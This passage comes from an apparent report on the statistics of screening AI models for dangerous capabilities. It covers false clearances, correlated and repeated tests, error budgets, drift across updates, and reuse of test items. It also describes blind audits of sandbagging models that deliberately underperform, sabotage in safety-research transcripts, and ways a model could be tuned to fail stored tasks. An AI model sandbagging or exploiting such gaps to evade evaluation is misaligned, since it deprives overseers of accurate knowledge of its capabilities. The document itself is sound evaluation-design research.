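Benchmark designers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that resists one of them will tend to resist the others. The correction that reduced 200 related models to 48 applies here too. With 500 prompts in 20 families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, it leaves the equivalent of about 147 independent prompts. The chance of falsely clearing a model with a 1% harm rate then rises from 0.7% to 23%. This correction is crude. A beta-binomial model, which allows the harm rate to vary between families and which Kaur considers more principled, gives about 8%, so even this weak correlation makes false clearance more than ten times as likely.

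Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Kaur points out that the card gives the share of prompts that produced harm but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is the figure that matters to users.

When an expert attacker sends 100 probes, basing each one on the reply to the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial. The probes share one person's knowledge and strategy, so if the strategy is wrong, they will probably all fail. A second trial requires someone else to start from scratch without seeing the first attempt.

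A single campaign can still be as informative as thousands of benchmark prompts. In an example with invented numbers, Kaur supposes that a campaign succeeds against 90% of hazardous models and 10% of benign ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is hazardous fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to lower the odds that much at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of benign models, even five failed campaigns lower the odds by less than a factor of nine.

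The 90% has to come from a positive control, a model known to have the capability. Even ten successes in ten campaigns against it would show, at 95% confidence, only that the sensitivity is above 74%. If the screened model sandbags and the control does not, the measured sensitivity will be too high. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests detect the capability.

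### Stopping a test early

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi formally test whether a capability is absent. Their null hypothesis is that the model's success rate is at or above a safety threshold, so a false clearance is a Type I error. Their exact test calculates the probability of seeing so few successes if the rate were right at the threshold.

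They applied it to published data and reported that several widely cited evaluations that found no dangerous capability were too small to support the policy claims based on them. Some tests are too small for any result to support the claim. For example, if the threshold is a 10% success rate, a model exactly at the threshold has a 35% chance of failing all ten trials, so ten failures would not be enough to show that a model is below it.

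They also propose a sequential probability ratio test, which they say needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. After every trial, the testers update the likelihood ratio between a hazardous and a benign success rate, and they stop once the ratio is high or low enough.

Suppose the hazardous rate is 10%, the benign rate is 1%, and the testers stop when the likelihood ratio reaches 19 to 1 either way. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.91 in favour of benign, and each success multiplies it by ten in favour of hazardous. Thirty-one straight failures clear the model. One success raises the requirement to 56 failures, and two successes within the first 19 attempts flag it. The test falsely clears a hazardous model about 5% of the time. A benign model goes through about 40 trials on average, about a third fewer than the 61 needed in a fixed-length test with similar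 error rates.

Testers can safely stop early only if their stopping rule accounts for each look at the results. Using the three designs in the table above, testers might run 299 trials, see one success, extend to 473, see a second, and extend to 628. Each design has a false-clearance rate of 5% by itself, but a model that succeeds on 1% of trials passes about 9% of the time if it gets all three chances. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying control programs trained by trial and error, recommends extending the sample only while certification still looks feasible. An agency that adopted this practice would save effort but would need stricter limits at each look.

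In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) constructed a limit on risk that stays valid however often testers check it. Their method works like betting against the claim that the risk is still high. If the claim is true and the bets are fair, a gambler has at most a one in 20 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20.

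One method puts an upper bound on the probability that the next session will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen before. On records of coding agents, this bound was tighter than a standard estimate corrected for repeated looks at the data. The method does not estimate whether a model can carry out a named attack. Its basic version assumes that testers draw tasks at random from real use, so it suits accidental failures better than deliberate misuse, which may be rare in ordinary traffic.

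### Testing for several hazards

A mandate will probably cover more than one danger. If an agency runs ten tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the errors are independent, about 40% of benign models will set off at least one alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). As with related models, the figure is lower if the tests tend to give the same result.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Each of the ten tests would then have a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. But assuming two equal bell curves, raising the cut-off that far would reduce each test's sensitivity from 90% to about 64%, which would more than triple its false clearances.

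Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also adapt a less strict correction, the Simes method. It ranks the results from most to least alarming and applies a looser limit at each successive rank, so several moderately alarming results can together trigger a flag. The method can exceed its stated error rate when results are negatively correlated, but only slightly. *On the false discovery rate of one-sided p-values under Gaussian dependence* (2026) proves that, for bell-curve test statistics with no positive correlations, a nominal 5% error rate is in fact at most 5.147%. The choice of null hypothesis matters more, because rejecting the null that the model is benign in every area means it is hazardous in at least one, while rejecting the null that it is hazardous in every area means only that it is benign in at least one, which is no reason to release it.

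Unlike false alarms, false clearances do not become more likely as tests are added. Suppose the mandate allows release only if a model passes all ten tests, and a model is hazardous in cyber alone. If it passes the cyber test 10% of the time, the other nine tests cannot raise its chance of a false clearance above 10%, because passing them does not excuse failing the cyber test. If the tests are independent and each of the other nine has a 5% false alarm rate, the model passes all ten 6.3% of the time. The 10% limit holds even if the tests are correlated, so the agency needs no Bonferroni correction for false clearances.

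A correction for multiple tests is needed if each clearance has its own consequence. For example, a mandate might let developers drop cyber safeguards after a clean cyber test and biological safeguards after a clean biological test. If a model is hazardous in all ten areas and each test has a false-clearance rate of 5%, the developer has a 40% chance of wrongly dropping at least one set of safeguards. Dividing the 5% by ten would raise the number of clean trials needed per capability from 299 to 528, at a rate of 1%.

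The chance of a false clearance also rises when a model needs to pass only one of several tests. If a developer may use the best result from three independent cyber tests, each with a false-clearance rate of 10%, a hazardous model passes 27% of the time. Repeated submissions raise the risk in the same way.

Tests taken in a fixed order can avoid the correction. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026), for example, applies a Bonferroni correction to computations that it tests separately, but not to tests in which a machine must pass each stage before it attempts the next. The machine can get credit beyond its ability only if it passes the first stage that is too hard for it, and the chance of wrongly passing that stage is at most 5%.

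### Why the highest danger detected is a lower bound

A screen for one threshold gives a yes or a no, but some agencies will also want to know how dangerous models have become over time. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) modeled this kind of measurement mathematically. They place danger on a single scale and assume testers have tests for each level. A system always fails tests above its true level, and may also fail tests at or below it because the tests are imperfect. The testers report the highest level that any test detected.

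That figure is a lower bound because the model excludes false alarms. If tests detect danger at a constant rate k per unit of the scale, the probability that all tests within a distance d below the true level miss it is e^(−kd). The average gap between the true and detected levels soon settles near 1/k, so better tests reduce the gap without eliminating it.

Detection lags behind capability. In one simulation, danger rises by one unit per time step, and the threshold is halfway up a ten-unit scale. Good tests detect the crossing half a step late on average. Tests with a quarter of the detection rate are 1.5 steps late and miss the crossing in just under 10% of cases. If testing becomes very weak one unit above the threshold, the poorer tests miss 40% of crossings and the better ones miss about 10%. If the threshold is within the weakly tested region, both miss more than 80%.

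Bova and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget should be split between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They argue that competition works against this split, because developers under pressure to release have little time to build harder tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that developers cannot run evaluations constantly, so a model may cross a threshold between two evaluations, which delays detection.

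The simulations illustrate how the errors could behave, but their numbers are not estimates for any real test. Bova and colleagues say that false alarms are plausible in practice and that detection rates are difficult to infer from published evaluations. They also assume that an unchanged test keeps giving the same result, so testers learn something new only from a new test or a more capable system. The formula (1 − p)ⁿ instead assumes that each attempt is independent. Real tests fall between the two, because repeating a task averages out chance variation but does not correct for a poor prompt.

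## What repeated testing does to the error rates

The error rates given so far apply when models are screened once. Re-testing commonly takes four forms. The agency may repeat a test on an unchanged model to get a more precise result. It may re-test only the models it has flagged, to confirm the alarm. The developer may resubmit a flagged model, changed or unchanged. The agency may also test each new version of a model it has already screened.

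Whether more testing makes a screen stricter depends on how the agency combines the results and on whether the tests tend to produce the same errors.

### One model, five tests

Suppose the agency runs the example screen, with its sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95%, five times on the same model, and the errors are independent. If one pass is enough for release, a hazardous model has five chances to get through, so the false-clearance rate rises from 10% to 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). If one alarm is enough to block release, a benign model has five chances to set one off, so the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). Each rule nearly eliminates the other error, while a majority vote reduces both. The last two columns show each rule's results for 200 models, four of them hazardous.

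| Rule | False-clearance rate | False-alarm rate | False clearances | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single test | 10% | 5% | 0.4 | 9.8 |
| Five tests, one pass is enough | 41% | almost 0 | 1.6 | almost 0 |
| Five tests, one alarm blocks | 0.001% | 23% | almost 0 | 44 |
| Five tests, majority decides | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.2 |

The rule also determines who gains from another test. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares the null hypothesis of an audit to a legal presumption. If the law presumes that a model is benign and one alarm overturns the presumption, an auditor can keep testing until an alarm comes. A developer can likewise keep submitting a model until it passes, if one pass is enough to overturn a presumption that it is hazardous. As with early stopping, the stated error rate holds only if the rule accounts for every extra test.

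*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives an example of errors accumulating over repeated runs, though in a refusal test rather than a capability test. A model answered each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, with no change in wording, and a request counted as a success for the attacker if any of its 100 answers was scored as one. An automatic scorer that looked only for stock refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes. Two other automatic scorers counted 80% and 50%, and manual inspection found about 42%.

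Part of the increase from repetition is real, because a model that refuses once may comply on a later try. But a scorer that misreads one harmless answer in 50 has an 87% chance of misreading at least one of 100 such answers. If a single hit decides the result, testers need a much more accurate scorer for 100 runs than for one.

### Confirming an alarm

Running five tests on all 200 models would be expensive. The agency could instead retest only the models that the first test flags, an expected 13.4, and block only those flagged again. If the second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent, the agency would expect 3.24 correct alarms and 0.49 false ones. The share of alarms that are correct would rise from 27% to 87%.

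Two flags have a combined likelihood ratio of 18 × 18 = 324, which turns prior odds of 1 to 49 into 6.6 to 1, or a probability of about 87%. The agency could also make 87% of its alarms correct by raising the cut-off of a single test, but sensitivity would then fall to about 48%, assuming the scores of hazardous and safe models follow bell curves of equal width.

Confirmation also reduces sensitivity, from 90% to 81%, because a hazardous model now has two chances to pass. Expected false clearances rise from 0.4 to 0.76 a year. The agency can recover part of the lost sensitivity by lowering the first test's cut-off. If the first test catches 97% of hazardous models, it also flags about 15% of benign ones, so 33 models need the second test. Overall sensitivity is then 87%, and 71% of confirmed alarms are correct.

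### When tests make the same mistake

These figures assume that each test makes its mistakes independently. Mistakes caused by a poor prompt, by contrast, recur whenever testers use it again.

Suppose half of the 10% misses are permanent. The screen then never detects 5% of hazardous models, and it misses each of the others about 5.3% of the time. Five tests under the one-alarm rule still miss 5% of hazardous models, instead of one in 100,000, and 50 tests would miss just as many. Under the one-pass rule, this correlation between tests helps the agency, because a model flagged once is likely to be flagged again. After five tests, the false-clearance rate is 27.5% instead of 41%.

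Correlated errors also make a second test much less useful for confirming a flag. Suppose half of the false alarms also recur on every retest, perhaps because some benign models have memorised the solutions. A second flag then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8, and 40% of confirmed alarms are correct instead of 87%. The second test should therefore change whatever might have caused the mistake, for example by using new tasks, a different scorer, or other testers who write their own prompts.

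*The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) uses a mathematical model of release decisions to estimate how many more tests are needed when their results are correlated. A candidate's score on each test combines a component shared across all the tests with independent noise. For an unacceptable candidate, the shared component represents how well its flaw escapes the whole set of tests. The larger this component, the more strongly the results are correlated.

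Pollanen assumed that each test passes 30% of unacceptable candidates and fails 5% of acceptable ones, and that a candidate must pass every test. The target was that 99% of cleared candidates be acceptable:

| Correlation between scores | Tests needed | Acceptable candidates that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

These numbers are so extreme partly because Pollanen assumed 100 unacceptable candidates for every acceptable one, whereas in the 200-model example 98% of models are benign before any test. But the reason for the increase also applies to hazard screening. With 20 independent tests, requiring one more pass cuts false clearances by a factor of six or more. At a correlation of 0.3, it cuts them by a factor of only 1.5 to 4, because the next test will probably miss a flaw that several tests have already missed.

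An agency that guesses the correlation between tests can badly misjudge how many false releases to expect. In another of Pollanen's examples, a team puts 500 candidates through 12 tests, assumes a correlation of 0.2, and expects 0.4 false releases. If the true correlation is 0.4, it should expect 4.3. To measure the correlation, the team needs candidates whose true status it already knows. It has to measure acceptable and unacceptable candidates separately, because in a mixed group, general differences in quality would make the tests look more strongly correlated than they are.

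Pollanen also considers rules that let a candidate fail some tests, such as requiring 15 passes out of 20. If the tests are independent, this rule meets the 99% target and keeps nearly all acceptable candidates. If the tests have a correlation of 0.3, even requiring 20 passes out of 20 does not meet the target. Allowing some failures makes sense only when all the tests measure the same thing, so an agency could do so for 20 cyber tests but should not let a good cyber result make up for a bad biological one.

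### Resubmissions and new versions

Resubmitting an unchanged model once affects error rates in the same way as a confirmation test, since a flagged model is cleared if it passes the second test. But confirmation ends after one more test, whereas a developer with a valuable model has reason to keep resubmitting it. If errors are independent, a hazardous model has a 19% chance of passing within two attempts, 41% within five and 65% within ten.

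Models that return for re-testing are also more likely to be hazardous than those in the first round. In the example, 27% of flagged models are hazardous, compared with 2% of all models. If all 13.4 flagged models return unchanged for one more test, about 9.7 of them pass, and 3.7% of those are hazardous, compared with 0.2% of models that passed the first time. An agency that keeps only the record of the pass would treat the two groups as equally safe.

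A developer who changes a flagged model before resubmitting it may have removed the dangerous ability, or may have trained the model to do badly on the kinds of tasks that led to the flag, leaving the ability largely intact. Passing a re-test that uses similar tasks does not show which of these happened.

Testing new versions can produce false clearances even when nobody is trying to beat the screen. If a developer submits 24 hazardous versions over several years, and each has a 5% chance of being falsely cleared, the chance that at least one is cleared is 71%. Using new tasks for every version does not solve this because, as Cen and Alur point out, independent samples do not by themselves limit the chance of an error somewhere in a series of audits. They add that the problem gets worse when the number of audits is unknown in advance or depends on earlier results.

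### Spreading one error budget over many attempts

An agency can limit this accumulation by setting a fixed total probability of false clearance, called an error budget, and dividing it among all attempts. With a total of 5%, it could allow 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous allowance for each later one. The chance of at least one false clearance is never more than the sum of the chances for each attempt, so it stays within 5% however many attempts there are. This holds even if the errors are correlated, provided that each test meets its own limit.

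The drawback is that later attempts become very hard to pass. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) compares three ways of managing the budget by simulating 5,000 sequences in which an AI system goes through 24 rounds of approval. Each round depends on a test of 400 tasks, and a system is unacceptable if it fails on 5% or more of its tasks in use. On average, the system was acceptable in 70% of the rounds, with a failure rate of 2%. In the rest, its failure rate was exactly 5%, the lowest unacceptable rate.

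The halving schedule starts from a total of 5%, while a fixed reset allows a new 5% at every approval. The third method, alpha-investing, treats the permitted error as an account. If a test at error level α does not clear the system, the account loses α/(1 − α), and if it does, the account gains up to 5 percentage points. This limits false clearances relative to all clearances, but not the chance of ever making a false clearance.

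| Schedule | Sequences with a false clearance | False clearances relative to all clearances | Acceptable systems cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 1% | 0.3% | 21% |
| Fixed reset | 23% | 1.6% | 94% |
| Alpha-investing | 34% | 2.7% | 92% |

Halving the allowed false-clearance rate with each attempt prevented nearly all false clearances but also rejected most acceptable systems. Almost no acceptable systems were cleared after the fifteenth attempt. As the allowance shrinks, a system eventually has to pass every task in a 400-task test, which a system with a 2% failure rate does only 0.03% of the time.

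In this simulation, alpha-investing produced more false clearances than the fixed reset and cleared slightly fewer acceptable systems. It has an advantage in cases the simulation did not cover. If all 24 systems were at the boundary, a fixed reset could produce at least one false clearance in up to 71% of sequences. Alpha-investing would keep that figure to 5% or less, because a developer with no acceptable systems has almost no way to refill the account.

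A developer might exploit those refills by submitting harmless variants to build up an allowance for a riskier model. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) notes that a manufacturer can inflate its number of approvals by alternating between two similar versions. One of the paper's methods therefore rewards only versions that demonstrably outperform the previous best. Hazard screening has no obvious equivalent, because a model can be benign without being safer than every earlier one.

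All of deVadoss's data are synthetic. deVadoss added the boundary cases after the first run because the original design could not show errors accumulating. In that design, unacceptable systems failed on 8% of tasks, and a fixed reset led to a false clearance in only 0.02% of sequences. The schedule therefore matters most for models close to the threshold, where chance errors are common.

Budgets also require a definition of one line of models, since a developer could otherwise rename a model and start again with a full budget. deVadoss suggests a single budget for the whole firm, which the firm may divide among its products as it likes. The firm-wide limit still holds as long as the shares add up to no more than that limit and the regulator can tell which products belong to the firm.

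### A budget that shrinks more slowly

Schedules other than halving can also keep the total fixed. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, use one that shrinks faster than halving at first but much more slowly later. They study AI data analysts, agents that run statistical tests and draw conclusions from them, such as whether an online shop should launch a new feature. An update can make such an agent more likely to report an effect that does not exist.

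Before an update goes live, a validator freezes the new version and simulates fresh datasets in which there is no effect to find. It then counts how often the version reports one. The update goes live only if the upper confidence limit on that error rate is low enough in every simulated scenario. The required confidence increases with each update. If δ is the total permitted risk of ever approving a bad version, update number r may use

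δᵣ = 6(δ − δ₀)/(π²r²)

where δ₀ is a small amount set aside for errors in the reference analysis that the validator uses for comparison. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the shares add up to δ − δ₀, however many updates follow. The proof also allows the developer to choose each update in response to earlier results.

Sun and colleagues tested validation on two analysts, with a language model proposing ten updates in each of 20 runs. One analyst judged whether two drug products deliver the same amount of active substance, and the other evaluated product experiments. Without validation, their error rates reached 9.8% and 18.3%, against a target of 5%. With validation, the rates stayed at or below 4.5% and 4.4%, and the final versions had 82% and 96% of the statistical power that the best valid updates would have given.

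In one run, the model proposed checking the experiment's data every day, which would have raised the error rate to 17%. The validator rejected the update. The model then proposed a rule that allowed an early launch only on very strong evidence, and the final version had an error rate of 4.3%.

The experiments do not establish the promised lifetime risk of 0.5%, because twenty runs without a bad approval are compatible with a risk of up to 13.9%. The guarantee therefore depends on the proof and its assumptions. One assumption is that the validator's scenarios cover real use. When Sun and colleagues tried the drug analyst on 690 other scenarios, its estimated error rate was above 5% in up to 24 of them, though never above 5.8%. Another assumption is that a version cannot tell a simulated study from a real one. A sandbagging model would violate this assumption, which deVadoss examines in a separate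 simulation.

The schedule applies to hazardous capabilities only by analogy, with a hazardous model in place of the bad update and a success on a dangerous task in place of a false finding. Suppose the agency allows a total false-clearance risk of 5%, calls a model hazardous if it succeeds on 1% of trials, and clears only models with no successes. The table compares the slower schedule (with δ₀ set to zero) with halving, and assumes that a benign model succeeds on 0.1% of trials.

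| Attempt | Clean trials, slower schedule | Benign model passes | Clean trials, halving | Benign model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 348 | 71% | 368 | 69% |
| 2 | 486 | 61% | 437 | 65% |
| 5 | 668 | 51% | 643 | 53% |
| 10 | 806 | 45% | 988 | 37% |
| 24 | 981 | 37% | 1,954 | 14% |

With a fixed limit of 5% per attempt, the agency would need only 299 clean trials each time, and the benign model would pass 74% of the time. But a hazardous model would have a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

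As with a single test, benign models are more likely to pass if the test allows a few successes. At the tenth attempt, a test of about 1,260 trials that allows two successes meets the same limit as a test of 806 trials that allows none, and the benign model passes it 87% of the time. Sun and colleagues could easily simulate new datasets, but an agency that needs hundreds of new cyber or biology tasks will find them harder to produce.

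A budget also covers only the errors that the test's statistics account for, so permanent misses remain.

### Drift through small updates

An agency might save effort by comparing each new version with the last and running the full screen only if the difference is large. But small differences can add up. Researchers on drug trials call this bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved, a series of approvals can end with a drug much worse than the first.

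Feng and colleagues simulated this for medical software that sorts patients into two groups. The manufacturer kept proposing updates that lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 percentage points and raised the other by 1.25 points, alternating which one fell. The approval rule allowed a loss of up to 5 points on one measure if the other improved. When the rule compared each update only with the last approved version, sensitivity and specificity both fell from about 79% to about 72%. When each update had to pass against every previously approved version, both stayed at about 78%.

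Comparing each update only with the original version also prevented the decline in that simulation, but it worked less well when proposals first improved and then fluctuated. The software ended at about 75% on both measures, rather than the 80% it reached under the rule that used all approved versions, because an update could lose much of the earlier progress and still look better than the original.

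In hazard screening, the drift would be upwards. Suppose a model succeeds on 2% of dangerous tasks, each update adds one percentage point, and the mandate's threshold is 10%. If each version is compared with the previous one, using 300 trials per version, a standard test at the 5% level detects the step from 2% to 3% only about one time in five, and later steps even less often. Roughly a quarter of the time, the model reaches the threshold without the test detecting any of the steps. The same test would almost certainly detect the rise from 2% to 10% if the agency compared the eighth update with the original.

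In the first stage of industry screening, developers compare a new model with one they already consider safe. This problem can arise there if each newly cleared model becomes the next reference. If developers keep the old reference instead, testers have to run it again with current methods, because better prompts and tools can raise the scores of old and new models alike. Comparing each new model directly with the mandate's danger threshold avoids drift in the reference but requires a full test each time.

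Feng and colleagues assumed that patients and data sources stayed the same, and their safeguards performed poorly when the ranking of versions changed over time. They also found no automatic rule that controlled errors indefinitely without rejecting many good updates. Two of their methods therefore control errors only within a moving window of 15 time steps and afterwards restore the error allowance used. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

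### Reusing the same test

The calculations for repeated attempts assume that the developer does not adapt the model to the particular tasks in the test. If the agency reuses the tasks, its feedback can help the developer adapt the model to them. In the extreme case, a model that has learned to fail every stored task but can still do everything else would pass every time, however many tasks the test contained.

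*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group at Purdue University, distinguishes this problem from two others. It studies AI systems that improve themselves by proposing changes and keeping those that score well. The first problem is that picking the best of several changes favours those that scored well by luck. The second is that more rounds of testing give changes more chances to score well by luck. Both would exist even with new test data in every round. The third arises only when test data is reused and the results of earlier rounds shape later proposals.

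In one experiment, a language model spent 200 rounds revising a program that classifies types of forest cover, with up to eight proposals per round. The researchers checked the accepted changes on separate data. Under one common selection method, 20.7% of accepted changes brought no real improvement. Their own method, REUSE, accepted no such changes. REUSE limits the language model's feedback to which proposal, if any, was accepted, and divides an error budget over every possible sequence of decisions.

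However, the experiment does not show that reuse caused most of the errors. A simpler method, which divided the budget equally over all possible comparisons and ignored the effects of reuse, also accepted no false improvements. With 2,000 test cases, it was so strict that the program improved by only 2.35 percentage points, compared with 7.02 under REUSE. With 10,000 cases, the difference nearly disappeared. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that reusing benchmarks often causes less overfitting in practice than worst-case theory predicts.

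In this experiment, accepting the best-scoring proposal in each round led to 75 false improvements over 30 runs with 2,000 cases. These did little harm, since the final programs were about as good as those from REUSE. That result does not carry over to hazard screening, where one false clearance can put a dangerous model on the market.

The reasoning behind REUSE does carry over to resubmissions. If the agency announces only "flagged" or "cleared", a developer who is still trying has been flagged every time. Since no other history of results leads to another attempt, the developer learns nothing about the tasks that it could not have planned for in advance. The agency can therefore use the same hidden test for several attempts, as long as the error budget counts them all.

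Announcing exact scores is much riskier. In a 299-trial test that flags a model for any success, a flagged model can have any of 299 scores, so two flagged attempts can produce nearly 90,000 different pairs of scores. To cover all of these pairs in the worst case, the agency would have to require more than 1,100 additional clean trials on the third attempt.

Even if the agency reports only a pass or fail, a developer who hosts the model during testing may be able to read every task in the server logs. The agency would then need new tasks for the next attempt.

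## Experiments on what capability tests miss and wrongly flag

The running example used an invented sensitivity of 90% and an invented specificity of 95%. To measure the real values, an experimenter needs models known to be hazardous, models known to be benign, and testers who do not know which are which. The benign models are necessary because a tester could catch every hazardous model by flagging everything. Testers who know which models are hazardous may keep looking until their results match what they know.

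The experiment also needs many models. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is above 90%, a screen must flag 29 hazardous models out of 29. To show that specificity is above 95%, it must pass 59 benign models out of 59. If the screen makes one mistake in each group, the required group sizes rise to 46 and 93. Repeated runs of one model don't count as additional models. Some of the models should be near the danger threshold, where the screen is most likely to be wrong.

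Building dozens of hazardous models would be expensive and dangerous, so the closest studies use models with ordinary, harmless abilities instead. They make some of these models score below what they can do, then ask testers to identify which ones.

### Blind audits of underperforming models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind audit by AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which scored at least ten percentage points below their real ability on some tests. The other three performed normally, but the team had given two of them harmless quirks to mislead the testers. A second team of three or four people then estimated how likely each model was to be underperforming. The tests included reasoning puzzles, programming, science questions and simple hacking tasks.

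In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They caught one underperforming model but wrongly suspected all three normal ones, and they recommended the other underperforming model as the only one fit for release. A measure of internal activity had flagged that model, but it also gave false alarms elsewhere, and the testers did not trust it enough to rely on it.

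One false alarm came from the testers' expectations about model size. The first team had taken a small model that the testers already had as a harmless reference and made it look larger. The testers expected a larger model to do better, so they put the probability that this one was underperforming at 95%.

In the second phase, the testers had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. The model they had missed improved so much after training on a single worked example that they were almost certain it had been underperforming. But they ran out of time before they could train the other underperforming model on the hacking tasks, and their estimate of the probability that it was underperforming fell from 93% to 49%.

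| | Underperforming models caught | Normal models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Practice game, simpler models | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Final game, without training | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Final game, with training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of testers are too few to estimate detection rates. When testers catch one model out of two, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 1% to 99%. The first team was also trying to win, so the final game resembles an audit of a dishonest developer more than a routine submission. The scoring rules probably led the testers to exaggerate their suspicions, because they could win only by giving every underperforming model a probability of at least 90%. The testers might have classified four of the five correctly with more time, but the researchers reached that conclusion after they knew the answers.

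An audit for underperformance also has a different aim from a capability screen, which only needs to establish what a model can do. Training on one example raised a normal model's score on science questions by ten points, which misled the testers. In a hazard screen, the higher score might be the more accurate one, provided that the user named in the mandate could also train the model. But training can also teach a model how to pass a particular test. At noughts and crosses, most models scored almost perfectly after seeing one game, because the computer opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the moves.

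Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove any underperformance, detected or not. It restored full performance in both underperforming models, although the researchers confirmed this for one of them only after the game. Models that underperform for other reasons may be harder to correct.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested a statistical method on a much larger group of normal models. The method flags a model whose pattern of responses does not fit its overall score. The researchers set the cut-off so that the method would flag 10% of 171 normal models. It then flagged between 18% and 100% of underperforming runs, depending on the type of underperformance, with ten or eleven runs of each type. A flag therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 2 to 10.

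The researchers chose the 10% figure, and it may not hold for models outside the original 171. The questions came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests used to test refusals, so the result does not give the error rates of a capability test. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports a related blind test in which a cut-off that caught 51% of sabotaged research records also flagged 31% of clean ones.

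### The same model under weak and strong elicitation

Researchers can find some misses without knowing a model's true ability. If a model scores higher when testers give it more time or better tools, the weaker test missed some of what the model can do.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison at AISI with six frontier models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They gave the models more tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) and let them submit more than one answer. The table shows the average gain from extending the usual token budget.

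| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

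The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because their usual budgets were already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%. But on HealthBench, a budget 600 times larger made almost no difference. An agency therefore cannot correct a low-budget score by adding a standard number of points.

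Scores rose by another 6 to 17 points on average when the models could resubmit and a task counted as solved if any answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right and 9 points when they were not. The more realistic condition depends on the danger being tested, since an attacker usually finds out quickly whether a break-in has worked, but someone in a laboratory may wait weeks to learn that a step has failed.

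None of those five benchmarks tests a hazardous capability, but AISI has found similar gains on cyber tasks. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. AISI later measured the length of task, in human working time, that a model could complete with an 80% chance of success. For one recent model, that length rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about four hours at 50 million.

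Even the larger budget may have been too small, because all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) found that more attempts and longer interactions also significantly raised the hacking scores of a smaller open model, with 32 billion parameters, although each increase helped less than the last.

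These comparisons measure changes in score, not false clearances. A model whose score rises from 5% to 30% was falsely cleared only if the danger threshold lies between the two. They also cannot measure false alarms, because nobody knows which of the models are benign under a given mandate.

### Why repeating the test does not help

AISI found that the longer a task takes a human, the more tokens a model needs to solve it. A fixed token limit therefore affects the longest tasks most. In AISI's simulated 20-hour network attack, no model finished with a limit below 30 million tokens. If testers stop every attempt at 10 million, the success rate p is zero for all these models, and the probability of n failures in a row, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 100% however many attempts they make.

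A partial loss of performance can be almost as bad. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. Suppose an agency flags any model that succeeds in at least 20% of its attempts:

| | Chance that the agency flags the model |
|---|---|
| 20 attempts, large budget | 89% |
| 20 attempts, small budget | 1.6% |
| 100 attempts, small budget | less than one in a million |

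The extra attempts make the result worse because they measure the wrong success rate more precisely.

Testing the screen on an older positive control may not reveal that the screen's budget is too small. AISI found that newer models gain more from larger budgets. If an older control scores about the same with a small budget as with a large one, testers may conclude that the small budget is enough, and then miss a dangerous ability in the next model.

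A large token budget is affordable for a single task but becomes expensive when many tasks are each run many times. At 50 million tokens, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60, so 300 attempts would cost around $3,000.

### When a model can recognise the test

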